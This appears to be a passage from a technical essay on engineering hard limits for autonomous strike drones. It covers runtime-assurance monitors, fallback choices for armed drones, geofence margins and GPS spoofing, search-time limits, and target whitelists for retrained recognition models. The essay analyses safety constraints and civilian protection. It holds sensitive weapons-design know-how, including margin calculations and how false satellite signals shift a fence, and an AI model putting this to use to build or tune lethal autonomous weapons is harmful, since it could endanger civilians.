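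In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn of nearly 9 g. His jet fell from more than 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the jet level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Castrejon (2023), in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, reports that Auto GCAS had saved 13 lives and 12 aircraft by June 2023. The figures come from the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system. They are good evidence that the method works in service, but they do not give a success rate because there is no matching count of crashes the system failed to prevent.

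The jet's problem is easier than the drone's for two reasons. Pulling up is almost always right near the ground, so one simple maneuver is enough. The jet also has a pilot. Auto GCAS must not activate if a subsystem it depends on has failed, and the pilot then flies without it. If the monitor on a drone with no radio link shut off in the same way, the unverified software would control the drone without any limit. A strike drone therefore needs the opposite default, so that it does not attack if its monitor fails.

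### Checking a stored plan at every step

Classic simplex requires engineers to prove in advance that the fallback controller works from every state in the recoverable set. The proof can be very difficult for a vehicle with complicated dynamics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces it with a check during operation.

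At each step, the unverified controller proposes a command. A second controller, which may be just as unreliable, builds a complete plan that starts with this command and ends in a condition the vehicle can remain in safely, such as standing still. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If every state in it is safe, the monitor stores the plan and the vehicle carries out the first command. If any state is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the vehicle continues with the plan it has already stored. The induction is the same as before, except that each step now ensures that the vehicle has a stored plan that is safe from its current state, so the vehicle must start with such a plan.

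Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the monitor never takes control away from the unverified controller if that controller proposes only commands from which a safe plan exists, the second controller always finds such a plan, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

The researchers tested the design only in simulation. In one study, 12 robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, and all the robots arrived without coming closer than 1.724 units to each other, against a required 1.7. In another study, simulated F-16s flew toward the center of a circle using neural-network collision-avoidance software designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft, this software alone let two of them pass within 175 feet of each other. Under black-box simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest distance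 was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, both versions were safe. The closest distance was 5,342 feet with the original software and 1,600 feet with black-box simplex, because black-box simplex interfered much less with the direct routes.

With 15 aircraft, the closest distance was 1,500.5 feet, half a foot above the minimum. That margin is meaningful only when the monitor's model matches the simulated aircraft almost perfectly, and a gust of wind would eliminate it. Mehmood and colleagues did examine sensor errors and disturbances for seven robots, and the extra calculation took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop. A laptop has far more computing power than anyone is likely to put in a $500 drone for this purpose.

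### Adjusting the command instead of switching

A *control barrier function* avoids the sudden change from one controller to another. It is a function h of the vehicle's state x that is positive inside a recoverable set, zero on its edge and negative outside. Here "recoverable" means that some available command can keep the vehicle safe, not necessarily that of one particular fallback controller. A command u is acceptable if

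L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The first two terms add up to the rate at which h changes. L_f h(x) is the part due to the vehicle's existing motion, and L_g h(x)·u is the part due to the command. The function α is zero when h is zero and increases with h, so h may fall quickly when the vehicle is far from the limit, only slowly when it is close, and not at all when it is at the limit. The filter chooses the command closest to the unverified controller's command from those that satisfy the inequality.

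For the drone approaching its boundary, h = 2ad − v². Let u be its acceleration toward the boundary and, for simplicity, let α(h) = h. The inequality becomes −2v(a + u) + h ≥ 0. At 25 m/s and 100 meters from the boundary, the drone may still accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s². At 80 meters it must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more, and at 62.5 meters it must brake at the full 5 m/s². The barrier function intervenes earlier and more gently than the simplex monitor, which would not have intervened until 63.5 meters and would then have braked as hard as possible.

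Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a related method, called Guardrails, on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with a fallback controller's command rather than searching for the closest acceptable command. On the VISTA, the fallback controller flew a level 180-degree turn. Its share of the mix rises from almost nothing deep inside the recoverable set to 100 percent at the edge.

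The September 2024 tests covered 14 test points in five flights, with limits on g-force, altitude and position. The pilot tried to exceed these limits. In one test he tried to climb above a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend below a floor of 18,700 feet, and the jet stayed between the two. In another he kept commanding rolls toward a geofence for about 25 seconds while Guardrails held the jet parallel to it.

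Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 points, although the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. They had modeled the jet's response as a simple lag that never overshoots, but the real response was more complicated, so the assumption failed slightly even on an aircraft that engineers know extremely well. Near the altitude floor, the jet also bobbed up and down as control passed back and forth, and Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary.

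A pilot who tries to break the limits is a good stand-in for a bad software update, since both send commands that ignore the limits. However, there were only 14 test points. If these were independent trials, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 19 percent. The first author also heads 3Laws, a company that develops safety systems of this kind. Earlier tests of the same approach were closer to the example drone's situation. A quadrotor flying at more than 100 km/h, slightly faster than the example drone, stopped before reaching a geofence.

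Blending suits a boundary or a speed limit, where half a turn or half the braking is a meaningful command, but permission to attack needs a switch because a charge either detonates or doesn't.

### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM International, a standards organization, published the first edition of F3269 in 2017. The standard is a way to certify civil unmanned aircraft containing software that nobody can certify by the usual methods. Nagarajan and colleagues, several of whom worked on the second edition, described that edition while members were still voting on it, so the final wording may differ.

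The standard divides the trusted part of the system into an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and one or more fallback controllers, which it calls recovery functions. These parts need the same level of assurance that the unverified software would have needed for its job. If an error in that software could be catastrophic, the monitor has to meet the most demanding level. The monitor must not use unverified data directly. On a strike drone, the recognition model's label is unverified, so a monitor that only compared it with a whitelist would not meet the standard.

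The most useful requirement is that the designer list the conditions in which the unverified software will operate and provide, for each one, a monitor that can detect misbehavior and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the designer must add it or rule out operation in those conditions. The design also needs clear priorities for cases where several monitors trigger different actions. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, an aircraft about to hit the ground and cross a geofence may avoid the ground first and cross the fence while doing so.

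F3269 lets a monitor watch the aircraft's behavior without examining the software's output, and Nagarajan and colleagues mention limits on duration, area, speed and altitude as possible uses. One stated goal of the second edition is to let manufacturers upgrade the unverified software after certification with as little recertification as possible. An army with a three-week update cycle would want this. But the standard does not specify which recovery function is right for an aircraft carrying explosives.

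### What the fallback should do on an armed drone

Designers of civil vehicles can usually find a fallback that harms nobody. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a car pull over and stop, a drone land at an emergency site, or a group of fixed-wing aircraft circle until humans step in. A cargo project at the German Aerospace Center uses a more drastic fallback, in which the monitor terminates the flight if the aircraft violates its geofence, to keep it from reaching a populated area. Bringing down a strike drone this way would leave an unexploded bomb on the ground, whereas a small cargo aircraft that comes down in an empty field is mainly its owner's loss.

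The least dangerous response is usually not to arm the charge, which then cannot explode unless the monitor sends a signal allowing it. This requires no maneuver, so it does not depend on braking distance or a working propeller. It also protects people if the monitor breaks down, provided that the charge stays unarmed when it receives no signal. It may even prevent the explosion when it is too late to turn away, as when the example drone is 20 meters from a vehicle and has 0.8 seconds left. The drone will still hit something at 25 m/s and leave a live charge in the wreck. If the charge is already armed, the monitor has to disarm it, which is probably harder to do reliably than never arming it.

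A drone that turns back could fly again, but it carries its explosive charge toward the people who launched it and may show the enemy where they are. The flight home takes energy and a reliable position estimate, and a bad estimate may be the reason the monitor intervened. From 5 km away, the example drone needs 200 seconds to return. If its battery lasts only for the 12-minute search, it must start back by 520 seconds into the search, even when nothing has gone wrong.

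Ditching, a deliberate descent to the ground, is quicker and keeps the drone away from its own side. But it endangers people who live or work where the drone lands, and a farmer or a child may find the charge months later. The enemy may find the drone first and learn from its computer, as Ukrainian experts did in Zaporizhzhia. A monitor can reduce the risk to residents by steering the drone towards ground that the commander checked before launch, but this also requires working navigation.

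Self-destruction destroys the charge and, in most cases, makes the computer unreadable, but the explosion happens at a place nobody chose as a target. Over an empty field, that may be the best outcome for the people who will later farm it. Over a village street, it could cause the harm that the limit was meant to prevent, and just after launch it could kill the crew. The drone therefore needs an interlock, a condition that blocks self-destruction in such situations, much as Auto GCAS is not allowed to pull up during aerial refueling.

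On most flights the sensible order is probably to withhold arming at once, then bring the drone down on checked ground, and use self-destruction only where an explosion would endanger nobody. To test any such plan against the coverage rule in F3269, the designer looks for an acceptable fallback at every point from launch to the end of the search. There probably is one over evacuated fields. Over an inhabited city, all four actions can injure people below or leave them with a live charge, so a designer who applied the rule strictly would not permit an autonomous search there.

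### Needless interventions

The developers of Auto GCAS required it first to do no harm, second not to interfere, and only third to prevent collisions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical to pilots' acceptance of the system. One pilot said that a single false fly-up, in which the jet pulls up when it is in no danger, would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

The developers therefore measured what pilots would tolerate. In a 1995 study, pilots dived toward the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that Auto GCAS may take over only when less than 1.5 seconds remain before the last moment at which a recovery would clear the ground.

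A drone's monitor that runs ten checks a second makes 7,200 decisions during a 12-minute search. If each check had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, about half of all flights would end needlessly (1 − 0.9999^7200 ≈ 0.51). To keep this to one flight in a hundred, the chance per check would have to be about 1.4 in a million. Real false alarms tend to cluster, for example during jamming, so they would end fewer flights than this calculation suggests, but those would be the flights in which soldiers most needed the drone.

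A false alarm does little harm if the monitor only blocks arming for a moment, but one that triggers self-destruction destroys the drone, and the tank it was searching for may still be firing. An irreversible fallback therefore needs stronger evidence of a violation than a reversible one. However, the drone travels 25 meters for every second spent waiting for another reading.

Pilots trusted Auto GCAS more because they could switch it off. Designers of a hard limit cannot offer an off switch, because a limit that users can switch off is no longer guaranteed to hold regardless of what the software does. Units may still remove the limit, as the Russian group did with the motor cut-off. To a pilot, each stop that the enemy triggered was a needless intervention.

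A drone could more safely copy two features of Auto GCAS. The system records data on every intervention, so users can check whether it was justified, and it has a second mode with smaller buffers for low flying. A commander could likewise choose a smaller margin before launch, within bounds that the monitor enforces. The specification should set maximum acceptable rates for needless interventions per flight and for missed violations, and testers should measure both with and without jamming.

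## Limits on area and search time

In the braking example, the monitor stopped the drone 1 meter inside its boundary because it had an exact position. A real position estimate may be wrong by 30 meters, or by far more if the enemy is interfering with satellite navigation, and a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air. The monitor therefore has to act well before the drone reaches the boundary. A limit on search time avoids most of these problems because it doesn't depend on position, but a time limit alone lets the drone attack anywhere it can reach.

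### How a monitor tests a position

A *geofence* is a boundary in geographic coordinates that the vehicle may not cross, or outside which it may not attack. Engineers usually store it as a polygon (a list of corner points joined by straight lines), often with a minimum and maximum altitude. The monitor checks many times a second whether the vehicle is inside it.

One common test, ray casting, draws a line outward from the drone and counts how many edges of the polygon it crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside. Another test computes the winding number, the number of times the perimeter goes around the drone. *Provably Correct Floating-Point Implementation of a Point-in-Polygon Algorithm* (Moscato, Titolo and colleagues) describes a version that puts the drone at the origin of a coordinate system. Each edge adds 1 for every axis it crosses counterclockwise and subtracts 1 for every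 axis it crosses clockwise. If the drone is in the middle of a square, each side crosses one axis and the total is 4. If the whole square lies to the west, one side crosses the western axis and the opposite side crosses it back, so the total is 0 and the drone is outside.

Computers round numbers, which can change the result. In one example, a point lies outside the polygon by roughly the sixteenth decimal place and the program places it inside. This hardly matters to a drone with a position error of 30 meters. More seriously, rounding can also produce the wrong count for an edge far from the drone. Such errors may always cancel out across the polygon, but Moscato and colleagues knew of no proof. They therefore wrote a version that returns either the answer exact arithmetic would give or a warning, and verified it with proof-checking software. NASA's *PolyCARP* provides the underlying algorithms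 as open source. On a strike drone, the monitor should treat a warning as "outside".

### A fence on flight and a fence on attack

A fence on flight keeps the drone inside an area, so the fallback controller needs room to turn the drone around. A fence on attack lets the drone fly outside the area but not arm its charge there. The monitor can enforce this fence by keeping the charge unarmed, which requires no maneuver. The example drone needs a fence on attack even if it also has one on flight, because its crew may launch it from 5 km away and it must cross other ground to reach the search area.

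A fence on attack must limit where the charge explodes. A strike drone explodes where it hits, so the monitor can check the drone's own position until impact, as long as it can still disarm the charge. If arming is irreversible, the monitor must account for everywhere the drone could go after arming. A drone that arms 500 meters from a tank could hit something 500 meters away in another direction if its software switches targets. Fragments can also injure people beyond the fence, so the commander should draw it some distance from any place it is meant to protect.

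### The margin inside the boundary

Suppose the example drone is a fixed-wing aircraft flying directly toward a straight boundary. Its true position may be closer to the boundary than its estimated position by the navigation error e. It continues toward the boundary at speed v during the reaction delay t, then starts to turn. Turning until it is parallel to the boundary brings it closer by one turn radius r.

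In a level turn with bank angle φ, the vertical part of the lift L supports the weight, so L cos φ = mg, where m is the drone's mass and g is gravity. The horizontal part pulls the drone around the curve, so L sin φ = mv²/r. Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan φ = v²/(gr), and the margin D is therefore

D = e + v·t + v²/(g·tan φ)

With an error of 30 meters, a delay of 0.5 seconds and a bank of 45 degrees, the margin is 30 + 12.5 + 63.7, or about 106 meters. If the drone loses its satellite signal and the error rises to 100 meters, the margin becomes about 176 meters.

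Civil regulators use the same calculation. *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), gives the example of a fixed-wing aircraft flying at 30 m/s with a bank of 30 degrees and a one-second delay. The resulting margin is 195.9 meters, of which the turn accounts for 159 meters and all position errors together for 7. EASA usually adds the margin outside the planned flight area, but it also allows operators to start from the outer limit and work inward. A strike drone needs the inward calculation because the commander has approved a fixed area.

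The default values may not fit a particular aircraft. *Operational Permit* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes a German tilt-wing drone that cruises at about 25 m/s, like the example drone, but can bank at 40 degrees instead of the assumed 30. The steeper bank reduces the turn radius from 110 to 76 meters. Baader and colleagues also measure speed relative to the ground, which matters in wind. With a tailwind of 10 m/s, the example drone approaches its boundary at 35 m/s, and the formula gives a margin of about 172 meters instead of 106. This is somewhat more than the drone would need, since it still turns at 25 m/s relative to the air.

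Corners require more room than straight edges. If the drone flies diagonally into the corner of a square, turning away from one side takes it toward the other. It needs about 1.7 turn radii, which raises the margin from 106 meters to about 151. The designer can use the larger margin everywhere or round off the corners of the inner line.

Ignoring the corners, a margin of 106 meters leaves 80 percent of a 2 by 2 km square for the search, and a margin of 176 meters leaves 68 percent. In a square with sides of 500 meters, the same margins leave 33 and 9 percent. A fence on flight may therefore leave the drone almost no room if a commander wants to confine it to a few streets. A fence on attack is more practical there because its margin doesn't have to include the turn radius. That margin is 42.5 meters as long as the monitor can still make the charge safe.

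### What NASA has proved and flown

The derivation above assumes that the fallback controller turns in whichever direction is better. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues examined a simpler controller at NASA. Their simulated winged aircraft must stay inside a circle. When it leaves a smaller inner circle, the fallback controller turns it counterclockwise until it faces the center, then flies it there. They assume only that the unverified controller has a maximum speed.

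They proved that the aircraft stays inside the outer circle if the ring between the circles is at least as wide as the distance it flies between two checks plus two turn radii. Two radii are needed because the controller always turns left, so an aircraft flying along the boundary with the outside on its left has to swing outward through a half circle before it comes back. For the example drone, with half a second between checks, the ring would be 140 meters wide. The inner circle would need a radius of at least about 255 meters, because an aircraft that is circling the center can never turn to face it. The model leaves out wind, altitude and position error, and position error may be the largest of these on a battlefield.

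*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, 2024) uses the gentler method that adjusts commands instead of switching controllers. In simulation, the filter kept a fixed-wing aircraft away from both a boundary and another aircraft. The mathematical guarantee ignores the aircraft's performance limits, so it no longer applies if the filter commands a sharper maneuver than the aircraft can fly. Molnar and colleagues tuned the filter to keep its commands within reasonable bounds.

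The most useful flight evidence comes from Safeguard, a NASA unit that enforces a geofence separately from the autopilot. Its boundary algorithms are simple enough that NASA has formally verified them. According to *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, commercial geofences usually run on the same processor and operating system as the autopilot. Open-source autopilots also have built-in geofences.

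Safeguard places two lines inside the hard boundary. When the vehicle reaches the first, Safeguard warns the autopilot, which can still turn the vehicle away. If the vehicle continues to the second, Safeguard triggers a separate mechanism that ends the flight, for example by cutting power to the motors. The second line is as far from the boundary as the vehicle could travel after termination begins, and both lines move inward as the vehicle speeds up.

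In one test, a drone with eight rotors flew at 8 m/s toward a forbidden zone above a road junction. The warning made the drone move back, and this happened twice more as it tried to complete its route. In another test, the autopilot ignored all commands, including the warning, and Safeguard forced a landing before the drone reached the zone. This test most closely resembles a faulty update on a strike drone. In separate flights back and forth across a boundary, Young and colleagues recorded no false alarms and no missed detections, but they do not report the number of crossings.

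Ancel et al. (2024) describe later NASA flights with small drones in which the system that assessed risk and triggered emergency maneuvers again ran independently of the autopilot. None of this shows how a geofence performs at 25 m/s against an enemy trying to corrupt its position data. For Safeguard, NASA added a second positioning system that uses ground transmitters, which an army cannot count on having beyond the front line.

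### A fence around the wrong place

Jamming drowns out the satellite signal. The receiver usually detects the loss, so the monitor can stop relying on the signal. Spoofing sends a believable false signal that makes the receiver calculate the wrong position. In an authorized demonstration in New Mexico in June 2012, Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin used false GPS signals to make a hovering helicopter drone descend. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to imitate, but a $500 drone probably has a civilian receiver.

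Suppose a commander approves an evacuated square of 2 by 2 km, and a false signal shifts the drone's reported position 3 km to the west. The monitor keeps the *reported* position inside the square, so every check passes while the drone searches a square 3 km to the east, where there may be an inhabited village. Widening the margin by 50 or 100 meters doesn't help, because the false signal has shifted the entire boundary by 3 km.

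The monitor can detect a large shift, such as an apparent jump of 3 km in a second, by comparing the satellite position with an independent estimate. If that estimate may be off by 100 meters, the monitor cannot reliably detect a false signal that shifts the position by less than that. The margin must therefore allow for at least 100 meters of error, even when satellite reception appears perfect.

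### How far other navigation drifts

Inertial navigation is a form of dead reckoning, which calculates a position from a known starting point and the vehicle's measured motion. Sensors measure acceleration, and the computer adds it up over time to get velocity, then adds up velocity to get position. A constant acceleration error b therefore becomes a position error of ½bt² after time t. If b is one thousandth of gravity, the error is 18 meters after one minute, 71 meters after two, and about 2.5 km after twelve. An error of 0.06 degrees in the drone's estimated tilt has the same effect, because the computer counts a small part of gravity as the drone's acceleration.

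Visual odometry, which estimates motion from changes between camera frames, drifts more slowly. On KITTI, a public benchmark recorded from a car around Karlsruhe, the best camera-based methods drift by less than 1 percent of the distance traveled. At 1 percent, the example drone would be off by 180 meters after 18 km. This is only a rough guide, since KITTI measures drift over stretches of at most 800 meters, and a cheap drone above a snowy field has a worse camera and fewer details to track.

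Matching the camera picture with stored terrain images can remove the accumulated drift in the estimated position when the match is correct. It works less well over uniform fields, in smoke, or where shelling has changed the ground. A wrong match can suddenly shift the estimate by a long distance.

Visual navigation also complicates a hard limit because it often runs on the same computer as the recognition software, and the supplier may update both together. The position source therefore has to stay fixed when the guidance software changes, or a fixed, independent source has to check it.

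### What to do when position is uncertain

The monitor can first widen the margin as the possible position error grows. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) includes a four-cornered geofence monitor that takes the satellite receiver's estimate of its own accuracy as an input. This estimate is useful under trees or near buildings, but it gives little protection against falsified signals because a receiver can report high accuracy for a false position.

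Widening the margin works for a limited time. In the 2 by 2 km square, a drone that starts with a 30-meter error and navigates by camera with 1 percent drift would need a margin of about 286 meters by the end of its search, which would still leave about half the square's area. With only the inertial sensors described above, the margin would reach 1 km after about seven minutes, and no permitted area would remain.

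The next option is to stop attacking by keeping the charge unarmed until the position is reliable again. This prevents an attack in the wrong place even if the drone's position is completely unknown, and the drone can resume its search if the signal returns. But it also rules out attacks under jamming, and jamming is the main reason the drone is autonomous. The designer therefore needs a navigation source that works during jamming and shouldn't just forbid attacks without a satellite signal.

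Ending the flight is harder to justify. The drone may come down among people, and a winged drone keeps gliding after its motor is cut. In an example from EASA, an efficient aircraft that loses power at a height of 150 meters glides almost 3 km, but comes down within about 151 meters if its control surfaces are set to prevent gliding. A strike drone probably glides less well, but it could still leave its permitted area.

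For most flights, the monitor should widen the margin until the position error reaches a maximum the commander chose before launch, and then withhold arming. It needs to end the flight only if the drone cannot determine its position again before its time runs out.

### A clock limits how far the drone can go

A clock can run without an outside signal. A cheap quartz clock that is off by 100 parts per million drifts by 0.07 seconds in 12 minutes, and the example drone flies less than 2 meters in those 0.07 seconds. The designer only has to avoid setting the clock from the satellite receiver during the flight, because a false signal can give a false time as well as a false position.

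The weakness of a time limit is the area it allows. A drone that flies at speed v for time t can reach any point within a radius of vt, so the area within reach is

A = π(vt)²

Doubling the search time therefore quadruples the area. The table shows this for the example drone, along with how far people moving at 1.4 m/s and cars moving at 50 km/h can travel in the same time.

| Search time | Drone's reach | Area within reach | Person on foot | Car |
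|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.5 km | 7 km² | 84 m | 0.8 km |
| 2 minutes | 3 km | 28 km² | 168 m | 1.7 km |
| 5 minutes | 7.5 km | 177 km² | 420 m | 4.2 km |
| 12 minutes | 18 km | 1,018 km² | 1 km | 10 km |

A steady wind moves the area the drone can reach without enlarging it. In a 10 m/s wind, the 12-minute circle shifts 7.2 km downwind, so the drone could get 25 km from its starting point in that direction.

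No commander can check 1,018 square kilometers for civilians, so a 12-minute limit without a fence barely limits where the drone can search. With a fence but no time limit, the drone may still be searching an approved area long after the people who left it have returned. The last two columns show how quickly the commander's information about the area goes out of date.

The limit on search time also limits the damage when the fence fails. If a false signal has moved the fence, or the position has drifted without the monitor detecting it, a drone with a two-minute limit can still attack only within 3 km of where its search began. With a 12-minute limit, a failed fence could expose an area 36 times as large. Where false signals are common, the commander should choose a search time that allows for the fence failing, even though an opponent can more easily wait out a short limit.

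The specification has to state when the clock starts. If the updated guidance software determines when the search begins, a fault could start the clock late or restart it. The monitor can avoid this by counting from launch, which it can detect with its own sensors. For a search area 5 km away, it would have to allow 920 seconds, with 200 for the flight there and 720 for the search. The drone could reach anywhere within an area of 1,662 square kilometers in that time, so the time allowed for the approach should be as short as the route permits.

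Even a clock that starts at launch leaves out the time between the commander's last view of the area and the launch. A fixed expiry time, such as 14:30, solves this. The crew would load it with the boundary, and the charge could not be armed after that time, however late the drone took off. The time limit should also apply to the end of an attack. At 25 m/s, the last 500 meters take 20 seconds, so a drone with a 720-second limit must start its final approach by 700 seconds.

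### Limits in weapons already in service

Weapons that search for their own targets had limits on area and search time long before current drones. Before launching Brimstone, a British anti-armor missile, the crew can restrict its search to a chosen area, and the missile destroys itself if it finds no target there. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the 1990s, circles until it detects a radar, then dives at it. If it detects none before its flight ends, it also destroys itself.

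These examples show that armies will accept limits on where and how long a weapon searches. They are weaker evidence that the weapons stay within those limits, because public descriptions come mostly from manufacturers and military users and do not include failure rates under jamming. Both weapons also cost far more than the $500 example drone, so their designers could afford better navigation than it is likely to carry.

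## Limits on the classes of target

Harpy and Brimstone also have a *target-class whitelist*, a list of the only kinds of object a weapon may attack. Harpy dives only at radars, and Brimstone searches only for armored vehicles. A $500 drone with a neural network can have an identically worded list, but the guarantee is much weaker. The older weapons look for a physical signature, such as a radio signal or a certain height and temperature, within bounds that engineers set. A drone's image classifier learns its criteria from example pictures, and each retraining changes them.

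### What the sensor accepts and what the designer meant

*Target profiles* (2019), a paper by the British weapons-policy organization Article 36, uses the term *target profile* for the conditions under which a weapon attacks. A simple example is an anti-vehicle mine that explodes under a weight of more than 150 kg. Almost no one who walks over it will set it off, but a school bus will, just as an army truck would. A profile only approximates what the designer had in mind, and how much the difference matters depends on what else is in the area.

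Testers can easily miss that a weapon attacks more than its intended class of target. Suppose a weapon homes in on the heat of vehicle engines, and testers try it only on armored vehicles. It finds them all, so they tell the commander that it attacks armored vehicles, but it would also attack a delivery van. A test of a whitelist therefore has to include many objects that the weapon should not attack.

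### Radio signals, heat and shape

Harpy's seeker homes in on the signal that a radar must transmit in order to work. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), the manufacturer's brochure, describes the weapon as fully autonomous, and IAI says elsewhere that a crew can launch it without knowing where the target is. According to Brookings, Harpy can search for two and a half hours, while HARM, a missile for the same kind of target, flies for about four and a half minutes. Two hours after launch, a commander knows little about who is near a radar he may never have located, so the protection of civilians depends heavily on the radar's signature.

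Airports and ships also use radars, and the seeker has to distinguish these from military radars by features of the signal. An update could change the stored list of signals. But even with a bad list, Harpy couldn't home in on a bus that transmits nothing. This part of the limit comes from the receiver, so it holds for every software version.

Armored vehicles give off no signal as distinctive as a radar's, so weapons against them combine several weaker signs. SMArt 155 and BONUS are artillery shells that each release two submunitions over the target area. The submunitions scan the ground as they fall and fire a metal slug at a vehicle that matches their target profile. SMArt 155's submunitions carry an infrared sensor and a millimeter-wave radar, according to *Top Attack SMArt155 In Ukraine* (The Armourer's Bench). General Dynamics OTS (2017) describes the intended targets as medium and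 heavy armor.

The BONUS Mk II measures an object's heat and, with a laser, its three-dimensional shape. According to *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021), both have to match, and the submunition treats anything too high, too low or too wide as a non-target. Engineers can read these bounds and check whether a particular bus falls outside them.

The Brimstone missile relies on detailed radar images. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) reports that the missile can reject cars, buses and buildings, but the source for that claim is a defense website, not test data.

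In 2017, SIPRI knew of only four operational loitering munitions that could find and attack targets on their own. All were Israeli, and their fully autonomous mode seemed to be only for attacking air defenses. Against armored vehicles, crews apparently preferred to use cameras and keep a human able to abort the attack. INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, described a similar division. Radar-homing munitions can be fully autonomous, while camera-guided ones need an operator to select the target. If reports are right, the autonomous Molniya and the V2U depart from this practice, since both rely on cameras.

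### How often the older weapons were wrong

*155 BONUS Sensor Fuzed Munitions* (Gerhardsson, 2002), a conference presentation, gives a rare public error count. In a test of 25 submunitions with real targets in the search area, 19 detected a target, three gave false alarms, and three self-destructed when they hit the ground. BONUS fires as soon as it detects something, so 3 of 22 shots, or 14 percent, went at something other than a target. With so few shots, the true rate could be from about 3 to 35 percent.

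The three false alarms did not surprise the developers, whose simulation had predicted four. Gerhardsson does not say what caused the alarms, and a test on a range with targets shows little about how the weapon would behave over a road with traffic. That version combined infrared sensors with a laser altimeter. BAE Systems now advertises an additional profile sensor that separates "combat-worthy targets from false targets", but gives no error rate for it.

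This false alarm rate is tolerable partly because each submunition searches so little ground. BAE Systems' *Bofors 155mm BONUS Munition* gives the search area as up to 32,000 square meters. The submunition falls at 45 m/s from a height of about 175 meters, so it searches for roughly four seconds. The 2 by 2 km square from the earlier examples contains 125 such areas. At three false alarms per 25 areas, searching the whole square would produce 15 false alarms. This figure does not predict how a drone would perform, because a drone has different sensors, but it shows why an error rate acceptable in a shell may be far too high for a drone that searches for 12 minutes.

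There seems to be no comparable public record for Harpy and Brimstone. SIPRI reports a claim that Kongsberg made to an audience about its Norwegian anti-ship missile, which compares what it detects with stored models of ships. The company said the chance of an accidental attack on a civilian ship is close to zero. SIPRI also cites a technical review which found that target recognition works reliably in good weather against a plain background, but that false detections increase significantly when the weather worsens or the background becomes cluttered.

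Jenzen-Jones notes that older sensor-fuzed weapons still in service have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Casualty reports rarely show whether this limitation was the cause. Human Rights Watch, as quoted by the Open Source Munitions Portal, reported that American-made CBU-105 sensor-fuzed weapons wounded at least two civilians near a village in Yemen in April 2015. The civilians may have been near a vehicle that the weapon correctly identified as a target, so the case is not evidence of a recognition error.

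### Accuracy claims for drones in Ukraine

Most published figures about recognition on Russian and Ukrainian drones measure something other than how often the software accepts the wrong object.

| Claim | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition range has grown from 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat, and 2 km in ideal conditions | CSIS, from interviews with officials and manufacturers | Distance |
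| FPV cameras cannot recognize targets at 500 m | A Ukrainian manufacturer, cited by the Institute for the Study of War | Distance |
| ZIR, a Ukrainian guidance kit, is precise to about 90 cm | CSIS, in a profile of the company | Where the drone hits |
| 70 to 80 percent of strikes succeed | CSIS, from interviews | Strikes with autonomous navigation |
| 1.6 percent false positives | CSIS, on the Zvook listening network | Microphones on the ground that detect aircraft |

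A drone could lock on from 2 km and hit within 90 cm of its aiming point even if it had chosen the wrong target, such as a tractor. Only the last row of the table gives an error rate for recognition, and that rate is for sounds. The best-documented mistake is still that of the Lancet-3 that hit a pile of debris. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Western experts doubted in February 2024 that the Lancet-3 could recognize objects reliably at all.

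ZIR's software can identify tanks, armored vehicles, artillery and air defense systems, and also infantry, civilian cars and minivans. A model that has learned what a car looks like is less likely to mistake one for an armored vehicle, so the civilian classes are not evidence that anyone attacks cars. But the drone's sensor can pick out civilian cars as well as tanks, and only software keeps the drone from attacking the cars. Harpy's receiver, by contrast, cannot detect a car that emits no signal.

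### Why the same list lets different objects pass

Let W be the whitelist and c_k(x) the label that version k of the recognition model gives to a picture x. The pictures that pass under version k are

A_k = {x : c_k(x) is in W}

The specification fixes W, which might contain only "armored vehicle". But A_k matters more to people on the ground, and each retraining produces a new one. A monitor that checks the label against W will report that every attack complied with the list, including an attack on a bus that version 14 labels as an armored vehicle.

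Retraining that fixes one weakness, as with the tanks under snow, can also change how the model labels other objects. Even if versions 13 and 14 both wrongly accept one civilian vehicle in a thousand as a target, they may accept different vehicles. A commander who has learned to keep the drone away from farms may, after the update, need to keep it away from bus stations.

CSIS documents frequent retraining in Ukraine. When a new type of drone or missile appears, for example, Zvook's developers need about a week to collect enough recordings for the model to learn its sound, and they then update all their stations remotely. The rest of this argument follows from how training works.

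Developers may not notice that a new version is worse. Suppose retraining raises *false acceptance*, the share of civilian vehicles that the model wrongly accepts, from 0.1 to 0.3 percent. On a test with 1,000 civilian vehicles, the old version would make one error on average and the new one would make three. But in about a fifth of such tests, the new version would by chance make no more than one error (e⁻³ × (1 + 3) ≈ 0.20).

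It is also harder to predict what a learned model will wrongly accept. An engineer who knows that BONUS checks height, width and heat can guess that it might mistake a large, warm tractor for a target. Article 36 points out that a learned model may confuse a target with objects that, to a human, look nothing like it.

### Objects the model has never seen

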